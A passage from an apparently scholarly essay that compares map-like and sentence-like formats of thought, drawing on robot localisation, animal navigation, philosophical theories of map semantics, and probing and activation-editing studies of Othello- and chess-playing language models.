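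This step has the feature that Fodor valued in logic. A mechanism could carry it out by responding only to the positions of the marks, not to what they stand for, and it would never produce an inaccurate map from accurate ones. So Bermúdez and Devitt's claim seems too strong as a claim about all inference. It is more plausible for inferences that depend on "not", "or" and "if", since ordinary maps have no obvious counterparts of these words.

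Reasoning also includes responding sensibly to uncertain evidence. Michael Rescorla, a philosopher of mind, argues that robots already do this with maps. A robot's map represents the geometry of its surroundings. The robot must also estimate its position on the map and revise that estimate as it moves, as Schöner (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Navigation*.

Suppose a corridor has three places in a row, A, B and C, each one metre from the next. The robot's map shows doors at A and C, no door at B, and a wall just past C. At the start, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to being at A and 0.5 to being at B.

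It then tries to move one metre towards C. Its wheels sometimes slip, so it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. It could now be at B either because it started at A and moved or because it started at B and slipped, so the probability of B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability of A is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability of C is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Next, the robot checks a door sensor, which gives a positive signal with probability 0.8 beside a door and 0.2 elsewhere. The signal is positive, so the robot multiplies the probability of each place by the probability of a positive signal there. The three products add up to 0.5, and the robot divides each by 0.5 to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

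| Place | Start | After moving | Chance of signal | Product | After signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The signal has changed the most probable place from B to C. Let b(x) be the probability that the robot assigns to place x, u the attempted movement, z the signal and m the map. The prediction is p(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x, u, m) b(x), summed over every place x where the robot might have started. The corrected probability is P(z | x′, m) p(x′), divided by the sum of this product over all places x′. This correction uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities based on evidence.

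The result depends on the map. If the map had shown only one door, at B, the same movement and signal would have given probabilities of 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16, making B by far the most likely location.

A robot may also be unsure which map is right. In Rescorla's account, it assigns probabilities to the maps themselves. Suppose it gives each of our two maps a probability of 0.5. The first signal does not help it choose, because both maps gave that signal a probability of 0.5. If the robot tries to move towards C again, the first map gives a second positive signal a probability of about 0.70, and the second map gives it about 0.32. If the robot gets that signal, the first map's own probability therefore rises to about 0.69. A thinker who has learned only that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles could similarly spread probability over maps that put the cities different distances apart.

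The robot's maps have no counterparts of "not", "or" or "if", and Rescorla thinks they do not even contain predicates, though others dispute that. Yet the robot revises its estimates exactly by the rules of probability theory. If that is enough for rational thought, rational thought does not require inner sentences. The robot can represent part of what "I am at A or B or C" means by dividing probability among A, B and C, without a symbol for "or".

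Blumson replies that this robot differs from a machine that deduces conclusions from sentences mainly because it uses probabilities. A robot could assign probabilities to sentences instead, and revise them in the same way. He is right that the case does not favour maps over sentences. In the corridor, three sentences about doors and a list of which places are next to each other would have given the same probabilities. But Rescorla needs only one example of a rational process that doesn't rely on logical structure, and Blumson's reply doesn't refute this one.

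Engineers chose the format of the robot's map, so the robot shows only what is possible. Whether any animal thinks this way is an empirical question. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla counts navigation among the mental phenomena that probabilistic models have already helped us understand.

### Maps and graphs in animals

In the early twentieth century, most psychologists explained a rat's route through a maze as a series of learned responses to stimuli. Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that this explanation was incomplete. As Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk recount in *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps*, he found that rats could learn shortcuts, which associations with particular places in the maze did not explain. Rats also learned routes through a maze when they explored it well fed and without a reward. Tolman proposed that the rats had acquired a "cognitive map".

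John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel turned this into a theory of the brain in 1978. They argued that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains maps that are literally spatial. Their main evidence came from place cells, neurons that fire most when an animal is at a specific location. Researchers later discovered grid cells, each of which fires at many regularly spaced locations, and cells that respond to the direction of the animal's head or its distance from a border.

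Place cells alone are better evidence of what information the rat has than of the format of that information, since each cell could be an isolated label for one location. Grid cells suggest more about format because their regular spacing could provide a measure of distance. The shortcuts matter because the rat uses what it has learned about one route to find another. But according to Robins and colleagues, researchers still dispute whether the information in these "maps" is always spatial.

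*Predictive Learning Induces Probabilistic Cognitive Maps* suggests how a system might learn a representation like the robot's without an engineer designing it. The paper describes a simulated agent that moves around using noisy signals about what it sees and how it moves. As its designers trained it to predict what it would see next, its internal states came to resemble the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign to its location and heading.

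Many of the abilities that suggest a map might instead depend on a graph, a set of places joined by links. The London Underground map is nearly a graph, since it shows which stations connect but not how far apart they are. An animal with a graph can combine familiar paths into a new route. But to cross unfamiliar ground in a straight line, it needs the distances and directions that a metric map supplies.

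A desert ant keeps track of its position by path integration, which means adding up the distance and direction of each stretch of its journey. If it walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north, the sum tells it the direction of the nest and that the nest is 50 metres away in a straight line. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that ants must therefore represent metric space, and that this is evidence of systematic representations and of computation with symbols.

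*Computation and Cognitive Maps*, a recent paper in *Mind & Language*, disputes both steps of this argument. On a metric map, the distance from the nest to a feeding place is the same as the distance back, so any system that represents one represents the other. The paper cites other results in which ants violate this kind of symmetry. It argues that a graph fits their navigation better, and that connectionist networks can account for graphs just as well as symbol systems can.

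The dispute bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that an animal able to learn a relation in one direction can also learn it in the other. In a graph, a link can run one way only, so an ant could represent the route from nest to food without representing the route from food to nest. If ants do navigate like this, it would count against the claim even for the simplest spatial relations. But an ant that uses a route in only one direction might still represent it in both. Path integration doesn't show that ants represent routes in both directions either, because an ant could get home by remembering a single distance and direction, without a lasting map of any other places.

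## Whether maps differ in kind from sentences

Map-like thought is a rival to the language of thought only if maps combine their parts differently from sentences. Blumson denies that they do, because both have reusable parts and rules that can apply to their own results.

### The case for a shared structure

This kind of structure requires more than parts that represent things. The three bands of the French flag stand for liberty, equality and fraternity, but understanding this flag doesn't help anyone understand others, because bands with these meanings don't occur in other flags.

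Contour lines are a better example. If the innermost ring around a hilltop stands for 480 metres and each ring outward stands for 20 metres less, a reader needs only two rules, h₁ = 480 and hₙ₊₁ = hₙ − 20. The seventh ring stands for 360 metres, and the same rules work for a hill with six rings or twenty.

Blumson has another reply, besides Evans's test, to the charge that it is arbitrary to start from whole rings. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that the same choice arises in grammar. We can build "John loves Mary" from "John" and "loves Mary", or from "John loves" and "Mary", and the sentence means the same either way.

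Blumson concedes that rules starting from rings do not specify what a piece of a ring represents, so that needs a separate explanation. Blumson also concedes that thought in maps might be compositional throughout but only partly recursive, since some of the productivity of maps comes from scale and not from such rules.

He does not accept that maps' resemblance to what they represent gives them their own kind of compositionality. In his view, resemblance explains why people adopt a system of maps, just as convention explains why they speak a language. One community might use a system because the resemblance is easy to see and another might use the same system by convention, but the same rules would give each map its content in both. To judge this claim, we need to know what those rules are.

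### Two theories on which maps predicate

A map of a park might be divided into four squares, with green standing for forest and blue for water. The two northern squares are green, the south-west square is blue, and the south-east square is blank.

Ian Pratt proposed a theory of such maps in 1993, which Camp describes in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018). He treats a map as a set of pairs, each made up of a symbol X and a location (x, y) on the paper. A function I takes each symbol to what it stands for, and a function μ takes each location on the paper to a place in the world. A pair is true if and only if I(X) is located at μ(x, y). If we number the columns from the west and the rows from the south, and treat each square as one location, the map has three pairs:

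- ⟨green, (1, 2)⟩ is true if and only if there is forest in the north-west of the park.
- ⟨green, (2, 2)⟩ is true if and only if there is forest in the north-east.
- ⟨blue, (1, 1)⟩ is true if and only if there is water in the south-west.

The whole map is true if and only if all three pairs are true and the park contains no other forest or water.

In *Parts and Places* (1999), Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi start instead from coloured regions, treating each region of a map as a name and each colour as a predicate. A function pairs regions of the map with regions of the world and must preserve contact and containment, so two regions of the map touch only if the regions they stand for touch. All the regions of one colour together form an "atomic map stage".

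Let a, b, c and d be the north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east of the park. Let F mean "is forest" and W mean "is water", with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The two stages have these truth conditions:

- Green: F(a) ∧ F(b) ∧ ¬F(c) ∧ ¬F(d)
- Blue: W(c) ∧ ¬W(a) ∧ ¬W(b) ∧ ¬W(d)

The map is true if and only if both stages are true.

The two theories agree about when this map is true, but Pratt adds a single negative condition on the whole map, while Casati and Varzi build negative conditions into each colour. Blumson uses Casati and Varzi's theory to argue that maps have logical structure. A map is the conjunction of its stages, so it entails each stage, and the stages together entail the map.

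### What a blank space means

Most people who look at the map of the park will conclude that the south-east has no forest or water. Philosophers call this the absence intuition: if a map uses a marker for some feature, a place without the marker lacks that feature.

Rescorla used the intuition that a map represents an unmarked region as lacking the marked feature to argue that maps do not predicate. "Snow is white" is true whatever the colour of coal, because attaching a predicate to one name implies nothing about other things. If green were a predicate meaning "forest", the map's two green squares would leave open whether the unmarked south-east has forest, but on this intuition the map represents it as having none.

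The usual reply is that readers infer the absence from what they expect of mapmakers, and that the map does not literally represent it. Blumson compares this to a conversation about whether to visit Spain or Portugal. If one person says "Portugal is too mountainous", the other will conclude that Spain is not too mountainous, although the sentence does not mean this.

Rescorla anticipated this reply. Imagine two copies of a map that shows a mountain range as two grey areas with a gap between them. In one copy the gap is uncoloured, and in the other someone has cut it out. Only the uncut copy suggests there are no mountains in the gap. Yet if blank spaces add nothing to a map's truth conditions, both copies have the same truth conditions, and Rescorla thinks they should then suggest the same things.

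Blumson answers that two statements with the same truth conditions can suggest different things. "Portugal is too mountainous and Australia is Australia" is true in exactly the same situations as "Portugal is too mountainous". But a speaker who adds the part about Australia may suggest that Australia is not too mountainous. The uncut map draws attention to the gap in a similar way.

Informal maps are also a reason not to build absence into the truth conditions. In Camp's example, someone sketches the route from a hotel to a party and marks a petrol station just before an important turn. Nobody would conclude that it is the only petrol station on the way. As Greenberg observes in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, people expect completeness from a printed map for hikers but not from a drawing on a napkin. His own theory captures this difference by changing one rule. The weaker version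 requires that if a region carries a marker, the corresponding object has the feature. The stronger version replaces "if" with "if and only if".

The absence intuition therefore seems to be a poor test of format, since it fails for some maps and holds for some lists of sentences. For example, if a departures board does not list Oxford, a traveller will conclude that there is no train there.

Rescorla has a second argument, which Aguilera discusses in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*. If we delete "Jack" from "Jack is hungry", what remains is neither true nor false, but if we delete a marker from a map, we still have a map that is true or false. This is a good objection to treating the squares of a grid as predicates that a marker completes. It is less effective against Pratt, because each of his pairs corresponds to a whole sentence, and deleting one sentence from a list leaves a list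 that can still be true or false.

Aguilera thinks that both Rescorla and Camp set too strict a standard for predication. Following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, she holds that predication requires only a way to refer to a thing and a way to characterise it. A mapmaker could draw a town's dot in red to show that the town has a hospital. Maps can predicate in this sense, because the dot refers to the town and the dot's colour characterises the town, even though no separate symbol means "has a hospital". But Aguilera agrees that maps cannot make general claims such as "every town has a hospital", so her argument reduces the difference between maps and sentences but does not eliminate it.

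### Camp's four features

Camp asks whether maps are "propositional" in format, that is, whether they combine their parts the way sentences do. She accepts that maps can be true or false, and that a long enough sentence could give the content of any map.

She compares five accounts of how the parts of a proposition combine, including predication and Merge, the operation that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for building phrases. She finds that all five share four features. Combination is digital, meaning it takes a small number of separate items, usually one or two. It is general, since almost anything can combine with almost anything else. Even "Julius Caesar was a prime number" is grammatical. It is asymmetrical, so swapping the names in "Bob loves Mary" changes the meaning. It is also recursive, because the result of one combination can be an input to the next. "Loves" combines with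 "Mary", and "Bob" combines with the result. Repeating an asymmetrical step this way creates a hierarchy of phrases within phrases.

Maps are much less general than sentences. A marker can stand for almost anything that has a location, but placing it on a map only means that the thing is there. Camp compares maps to family trees, which have a hierarchy, as sentences do. Two lines meeting in a family tree means that the people below have a common ancestor, so the tree cannot represent who owes money to whom. Camp thinks it is simpler to say that joining lines this way has a meaning of its own, which limits what the tree can express, than to suppose that family trees are as general as sentences and that people choose to use them for one topic. She says the same of placing markers on a map.

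Maps also seem to lack the asymmetry. If two markers share a location, the map represents both things as being there, whichever marker the mapmaker drew first. Swapping the church and station markers changes what a map represents, but only because the markers have different positions. Neither marker operates on the other as "loves" operates on "Mary". Camp says she has not managed to construct a map whose truth conditions change when the same marks are combined in a different order, though she allows that this may be "for lack of imagination".

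Finally, maps usually contain little nesting. A computer map may let the user open a building's icon to see a map of its interior, but maps do not usually allow unlimited nesting. Blumson's contour lines are a partial exception, since each height depends on the one before it, but the result is still a set of heights at locations, with no claim nested inside another.

Greenberg's theory supports much of this contrast. He finds that markers get their meanings from something like a dictionary, as words do, but that the whole map gets its content differently. He treats a map as a projection, in which parallel lines run down from a plane above the landscape, through the map, to the ground. The map is accurate only if each marked region lines up along these lines with an object that has the right features. One geometrical rule covers every point on the map, whereas the meaning of a sentence comes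 from applying rules step by step to a tree of phrases.

Blumson holds that geometry explains why people adopt maps. If Greenberg is right, geometry is also part of a map's truth conditions. Pratt's theory leaves geometry out, so nothing in his pairs prevents μ from matching neighbouring squares of the map with opposite ends of the park. Further rules on μ can exclude such matches, and Camp grants that Pratt's theory would then give the right truth conditions. So truth conditions alone cannot settle whether maps differ in kind from sentences. We also have to look at what maps can express and how they change.

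### What maps cannot express

A map does not have to be about a particular place. In Camp's example, the head of a chain of chemists' shops draws one plan showing where every branch should put its toothbrushes and cosmetics. Many shops can match the plan, so Camp suggests that its locations work more like the phrase "there is a place where" than like names. Aguilera objects that real quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", can range over anything, while a map can only represent where things are.

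Camp agrees that maps have little use for quantifiers apart from cases like this. A map cannot represent merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because it has to put that person somewhere, if only in relation to other things. To convey that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, a mapmaker could draw a gun beside every red shirt and rely on the reader to assume there are no others. But the map would then also represent where all these people are.

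Maps are similarly limited in expressing negation. A blank space can convey at most that a certain kind of thing is missing from a certain place. It could not represent that the church and the market are not both on Mill Street, a claim that leaves open whether one of them is there.

Camp concedes that special markers can help. Drawing on *Thinking with maps*, she suggests that stripes or flashing lights could mark the alternatives in an "or" claim, while a solid colour could mark the "if" part of a conditional and stripes the "then" part. Markers can also qualify one another. On a map of diseases, hue might show the most common disease in each region, the strength of the colour how frequent it is, and texture how reliable the estimate is. Camp argues that the structure in such cases comes from what the markers mean, not from how the map combines them, because a texture that stands for reliability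 only makes sense as qualifying another marker.

Adding logic to a map in this way can make it ambiguous. Suppose a town has two churches, one at A or B and the other at C or D. A mapmaker who uses flashing icons for "or" would put a flashing church at each of the four places. But the same map would fit a town with one church at A or C and the other at B or D. The four-cup experiment had the same structure, with one reward in each pair of cups. The mapmaker could give each pair its own colour, but would need a new colour for every new "or". A sentence can reuse the word "or" because its grammar shows which alternatives belong together.

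Blumson regards the lack of "not" and "or" as an accidental feature of ordinary maps, because other pictorial systems have them. In the graphs of the philosopher Charles Peirce, two statements side by side mean that both are true, and a circle around a statement negates it. To draw "A or B", one circles A, circles B, and draws a larger circle around both, which means that A and B are not both false. To draw "if A, then B", one circles B and draws a larger circle around A and the circled B. Repeating these steps can express any combination of "and", "or", "not" and "if" in elementary logic.

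Peirce's graphs show that logic can be expressed without a linear string of words. They don't show that maps can express logic, because a statement's position on the page doesn't represent a location, and the circles nest just as clauses do. By Camp's criteria, the graphs are closer to sentences than to maps. Someone could draw Peirce's circles around parts of a real map, but the result would be a hybrid that uses layout to represent places and nested circles to represent logic.

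### Moving one landmark out of ten

Camp's main argument is that maps and sentences differ in how we update them. Moving a church on a map necessarily changes its represented distance and direction from everything else on the map, whereas we can change one sentence in a set and forget to change the others.

Camp uses this to argue that a map is not a conjunction. We could print the green squares of the park map on one sheet and the blue squares on another. A conjunction only requires both sheets to be true, so it shouldn't matter whether they lie side by side or on top of each other. But if forest replaces the water in the south-west, a printer might update the green sheet and forget the blue one. The pair would then show the same square as both forest and water. On a single sheet, the printer would have to replace the blue with green. Casati and Varzi can reply that their theory does not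 allow separate sheets, because regions that touch in the world must touch on the map. Camp answers that they are then relying on the map's layout, not conjunction, to hold it together.

We can test the argument on a map with ten landmarks, which has 45 distances between pairs of landmarks. These are horizontal distances because, as Greenberg points out, an ordinary map does not represent differences in height. If we move the church, its distances from the nine other landmarks will normally change, and the other 36 distances will stay the same.

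Suppose we store the distances between ten places as 45 sentences, such as "The church is 500 metres from the station". If one place moves, we have to edit nine of them. If we stop after five, the list may describe an impossible layout. For example, the church cannot be 500 metres from the station if the market is 100 metres from the station and 200 metres from the church.

But we could also store ten sentences that give positions on a fixed grid. With the station at (0, 0) and the church at (400, 300), the distance between them is √(400² + 300²) = 500 metres. If the church moves 100 metres north, we only have to change its position to (400, 400), just as we would make one edit to the map. Its distance from the station is then about 566 metres, and its other eight distances will be right as well.

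| How the layout is stored | Items | Edits when one landmark moves | Can the distances conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn map | 10 markers | 1 | No |
| Sentences giving distances | 45 | 9 | Yes |
| Sentences giving grid positions | 10 | 1 | No |

Automatic updating depends on whether a system stores relations one by one or stores something that determines them all, so it does not separate maps from sentences. Ten points on a plane, for example, have 20 coordinates, three of which only set the layout's position and orientation. The other 17 determine all 45 distances between the points. A list of those distances has many more numbers than necessary, which is why they can conflict.

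The choice of grid matters too. If the positions were measured from the station and the station moved, we would have to edit the other nine.

Camp could reply that the map has actual distances between its markers, whereas the list of positions does not contain the distances and someone has to calculate them. But the visitor also has to use a ruler to learn a distance from her card. Camp notes that what takes one user effort may be automatic for another, which is why she bases her argument on updating instead.

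Her account of maps inside computers and brains makes the line between maps and sentences harder to draw. The elements of such a map must be related so that suitable operations on them automatically produce matching changes in what the map represents, but they don't need to be laid out in space. A list of grid positions may well meet this condition if the system has an operation that computes distances from it. As with Simon's list in numbered memory cells, the format depends on the operations as well as on what is stored.

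Maps and sentences still differ in how they can record distances. Someone who keeps a list of grid positions can add the sentence "The church is 500 metres from the station", which will be out of date as soon as the church moves. A map's layout has no place for a separate record of a distance, although a mapmaker can print a table of distances in the margin, which would need its own corrections. The same feature makes maps less flexible. A list of sentences can include "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" and leave the distance open, whereas a single map drawn to scale has to fix the distance too, as does a list of exact positions.

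Rescorla, in *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, describes the maps that robots use as having geometric rather than logical structure. This contrast fairly describes how a drawn map differs from a complex sentence with "if" and "every". The contrast is much less clear for simple facts about where things are, because sentences that give positions can store the same layout and are just as easy to update. Blumson is right that maps and sentences share a good deal of structure, though sentences can also combine in ways that maps cannot, as Camp says.

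### Tests of format

These arguments suggest five tests for an inner state whose format is unknown.

- What can combine with what? In a map, markers combine only with locations. In a sentence-like code, the same symbol can combine with many kinds of subject.
- Does order matter? The test is whether the same parts can fill different roles, as in "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob", when the difference is not simply one of position in a layout.
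- Can combination be nested? A sentence-like code can put one whole claim inside another, and repeat the step.
- How do updates spread? If changing one item leaves related items out of date, the system does not store them all in a single map. If everything changes together, it may have a map, but it may also have a list of positions.
- What can the system not express? Difficulty with "or", "if" and "every" would suggest a map, as would an inability to represent that one thing is north of another without also representing how far.

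## The board state inside Othello networks

To apply these tests to the Othello networks, we need to know what information their internal states carry and whether the networks use it. Othello suits this purpose because a list of moves does not directly show which discs are black and which are white.

### Why the moves do not show the position

The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can run along a row, a column or a diagonal, and every opposing disc inside it changes colour. The opening E3, D3, C5 has these effects:

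| Move | Discs that flip | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black plays E3 | E4 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 |
| White plays D3 | D4 | E3, E4, E5 | D3, D4, D5 |
| Black plays C5 | D4, D5 | C5, D4, D5, E3, E4, E5 | D3 |

The disc on D4 turns white and then black again, although none of the three moves is D4. D4 can never be played, since the four centre squares are full from the start and are not among the network's 60 symbols. Earlier flips also determine which moves are legal. If Black had opened with C5, the disc on D5 would have turned black, and White could not have replied with D3.

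### The first network

Li and colleagues trained one version of their network on about 140,000 games, most of them from championship collections, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games held back from training, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the random-game version, 5.17 percent for the championship version, and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. The network has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of how to detect rule violations in the network.

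The random-game version could not have done this by memorising games. Every game of Othello opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, so a quarter of all possible games were excluded. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time on games that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes on the random-game network were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4 percent on the untrained network.

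Mitchell worried that a probe might compute the board itself, but the same kind of probe recovered little from the untrained network, so the trained network must have computed much of the board state. The nonlinear probes' error rate also fell across layers, from 11.3 percent after the first to 1.7 percent after the seventh, as we would expect if the network builds up the position gradually.

### Editing one square

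After the moves E3, D3, C5, White can play D6, F3 or F5. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, D6 would no longer trap anything, but B5 would become legal because it would trap the black disc on C5. So if the network relies on its internal representation of D5, changing that representation should make it stop predicting D6 and start predicting B5, even though the input moves stay the same.

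Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game. They repeatedly applied the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's answer is from the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. This changes the activation in whatever direction brings the probe's answer closer to the edited board. They edited the activation for the latest move in every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because a change to one layer alone might have little effect: later layers also take in information about the original board.

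To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of top predictions from the network. Each illegal move among these predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. In our example, a network that ignored the edit would predict D6, F3 and F5, making two errors by including D6 and omitting B5. Across the 1,000 positions, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors. The edits reduced this to 0.12.

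The edits worked just as well on another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. In one such position, a disc touches no other disc, which is impossible in a legal game because every new disc must be next to one that it flips. The network cannot have learned what to predict in these positions from games that led to them, so its later layers must be able to use the board state in combinations that never occurred in training. This is good evidence that the network encodes the position and uses it to make predictions.

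Li and colleagues also measured how much each square mattered for a particular prediction by editing the squares one at a time and recording how much the probability of the predicted move dropped. In the random-game network, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For White's D6 in our example, these would be D3, D4 and D5. In the championship network many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if that network predicts good moves and not just legal ones.

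### Why "mine" and "theirs" worked better than "black" and "white"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that it was linear but that the probes had used the wrong labels. As he recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he noticed that some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colors when it was White's turn. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

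Representing discs as "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, is sensible for a network that has to predict both players' moves. Swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's, so the network can use one rule for both players, that a move must trap "their" discs between "mine". If it represented discs as black and white, it would need two versions of the rule.

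The choice of labels matters for a linear probe because a disc that stays black is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The product m × t is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

If the network stores m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two plus a constant, so its score for "black" has the form am + bt + k. The score must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

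| Player about to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | black | a + b + k |
| White | Black | black | −a − b + k |
| White | White | white | a − b + k |
| Black | White | white | −a + b + k |

The scores for the two black cases add up to 2k, and so do the scores for the two white cases. Since k would have to be positive to get both black cases right and negative to get both white cases right, no linear probe can get all four right.

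A nonlinear probe avoids this difficulty. For example, ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did something similar, combining whose turn it was with whose disc it was. If so, the probe did a small part of the computation, but the network did the difficult part, which was keeping track of flips.

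The argument also explains how Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white could be right just under 80 percent of the time at best. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is. About 53 percent of squares in their data were empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time.

Nanda trained separate linear probes for Black's turns and White's turns. Both were highly accurate, and their directions were almost exact opposites. Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe to label squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and it was right 99.6 percent of the time at its best layer. With the original labels, a linear probe was right 75.0 percent of the time and a nonlinear probe 98.7 percent.

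Editing the board also became simpler. We can turn D5 white when White is about to move by adding the "mine" direction for D5 to the activation in each layer. Such edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction, as if to remove a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are in one way more convincing than the original ones, because searching for any activation that satisfies a nonlinear probe might find one that works for reasons unrelated to the board. Adding a fixed direction is much less likely to do this.

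The failure of the first linear probes therefore showed only that the network did not encode the board linearly under the researchers' own labels. The network's state for D4 is better described as "D4 belongs to the player about to move" than as "D4 is black". This resembles the difference between thinking that the church is on my left and thinking that it is to the north. The first thought has to change whenever I turn round, even though the church has not moved.

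### How much of the score depends on flips

A probe could reach a fairly high accuracy without any information about flips. A square that no move has named is usually empty, and a disc often keeps its original colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to take this into account. The floor F is the accuracy that a program can reach from a chosen set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling C is the accuracy possible from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe with accuracy P recovers this share of it:

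U = (P − F) / (C − F)

A probe scores 0 if it does no better than predictions from the simple facts, and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the full list of moves determines the board.

As a baseline, Garg gave a program the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. For each square, the input recorded whether anyone had played there, which player it was, and how many moves ago. After E3, D3, C5, this board would wrongly show white discs on D5 and E4. The program learned to predict the real board and was correct about 81 percent of the time overall, but only about 65 percent of the time on occupied squares.

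Garg tested probes on the random-game network from Li and colleagues. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, a linear probe was about 99 percent accurate and recovered 92 percent of the headroom above the floor. The floor omitted only the effect of flips, so the network must linearly encode most of what flips do to the board.

With "black" and "white" as labels, a linear probe was about 74 percent accurate, below the floor of 80 percent for those labels. Garg also trained a linear probe on the network's activations and the no-flip board together. With relative labels, this probe was 18 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the no-flip board alone, but with black and white labels, adding the activations did not improve accuracy.

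Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45 percent of the headroom, which probably understates what the network encodes. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and reached 89 percent accuracy compared with their 98 percent.

The headroom, or the gap between the baseline's accuracy and perfect accuracy, depends on which simple facts the baseline uses. A program given only the move number and the square's location was right 62 percent of the time, and the linear relative probe recovers 96 percent of the headroom above that baseline. A program with rough rules of thumb about flips would set a higher baseline than the no-flip board and leave less for the probe to recover. Like any probe score, this measure doesn't show whether the network uses the information, which the editing experiments test.

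### Other Othello networks and chess

These results all come from one network design, but Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest of which have about seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Earlier training on ordinary language did not reliably help, and often made the models worse at Othello.

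Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal states by looking for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same games. They then measured how closely the two sets of activations pointed in the same direction, with 100 percent meaning exactly the same direction. The similarity ranged from 69 to 97 percent, depending on the pair of models and the type of game. In their illustrated examples, the square whose vector was most similar to that of the predicted move was also next to it on the board.

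Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, partly because probing each square separately cannot show how the information is arranged as a whole. That criticism is fair, but their comparison is less direct, because two models could have similar activations if both encode the move number or the most recent moves. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games, models with that much training made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time. The study shows that many kinds of language model can learn to continue Othello games legally, but it does not test whether each one encodes the colour of every disc or whether changing that information would change its moves.

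Karvonen (2024) also tested chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, training networks on 16 million games between human players. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of each square 99.6 percent of the time. Deleting a piece from a network's internal representation of the board raised the share of its moves that were legal without that piece from about 41 to 92 percent.

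Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and found that in most, the board states they extracted had no causal role in predicting the next move. This may be because they probed the last layer, where little computation remains for the board state to influence. Karvonen's probes were most accurate earlier, at the sixth of eight layers in one network and the twelfth of sixteen in another. Even so, we cannot conclude from a successful probe on one network that a similar network uses the information the probe finds.

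### From the moves to the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. How it works out the board is less clear. A person would start with the four centre discs and update the board after each move. The network cannot do this over a whole game, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves and has only eight. It has to work out each position from all the earlier moves at once.

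Empty squares are the easy part of the board state to compute. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer passes on information about which squares players have already used. Immediately after this step, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9 percent of the time. Some parts of the attention mechanism picked out only the moves of the player about to move, and others only the opponent's, which fits a code based on "mine" and "theirs".

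The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, and average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The encoding was a surprise because a list of flips would be most useful to a program that updated the board one move at a time.

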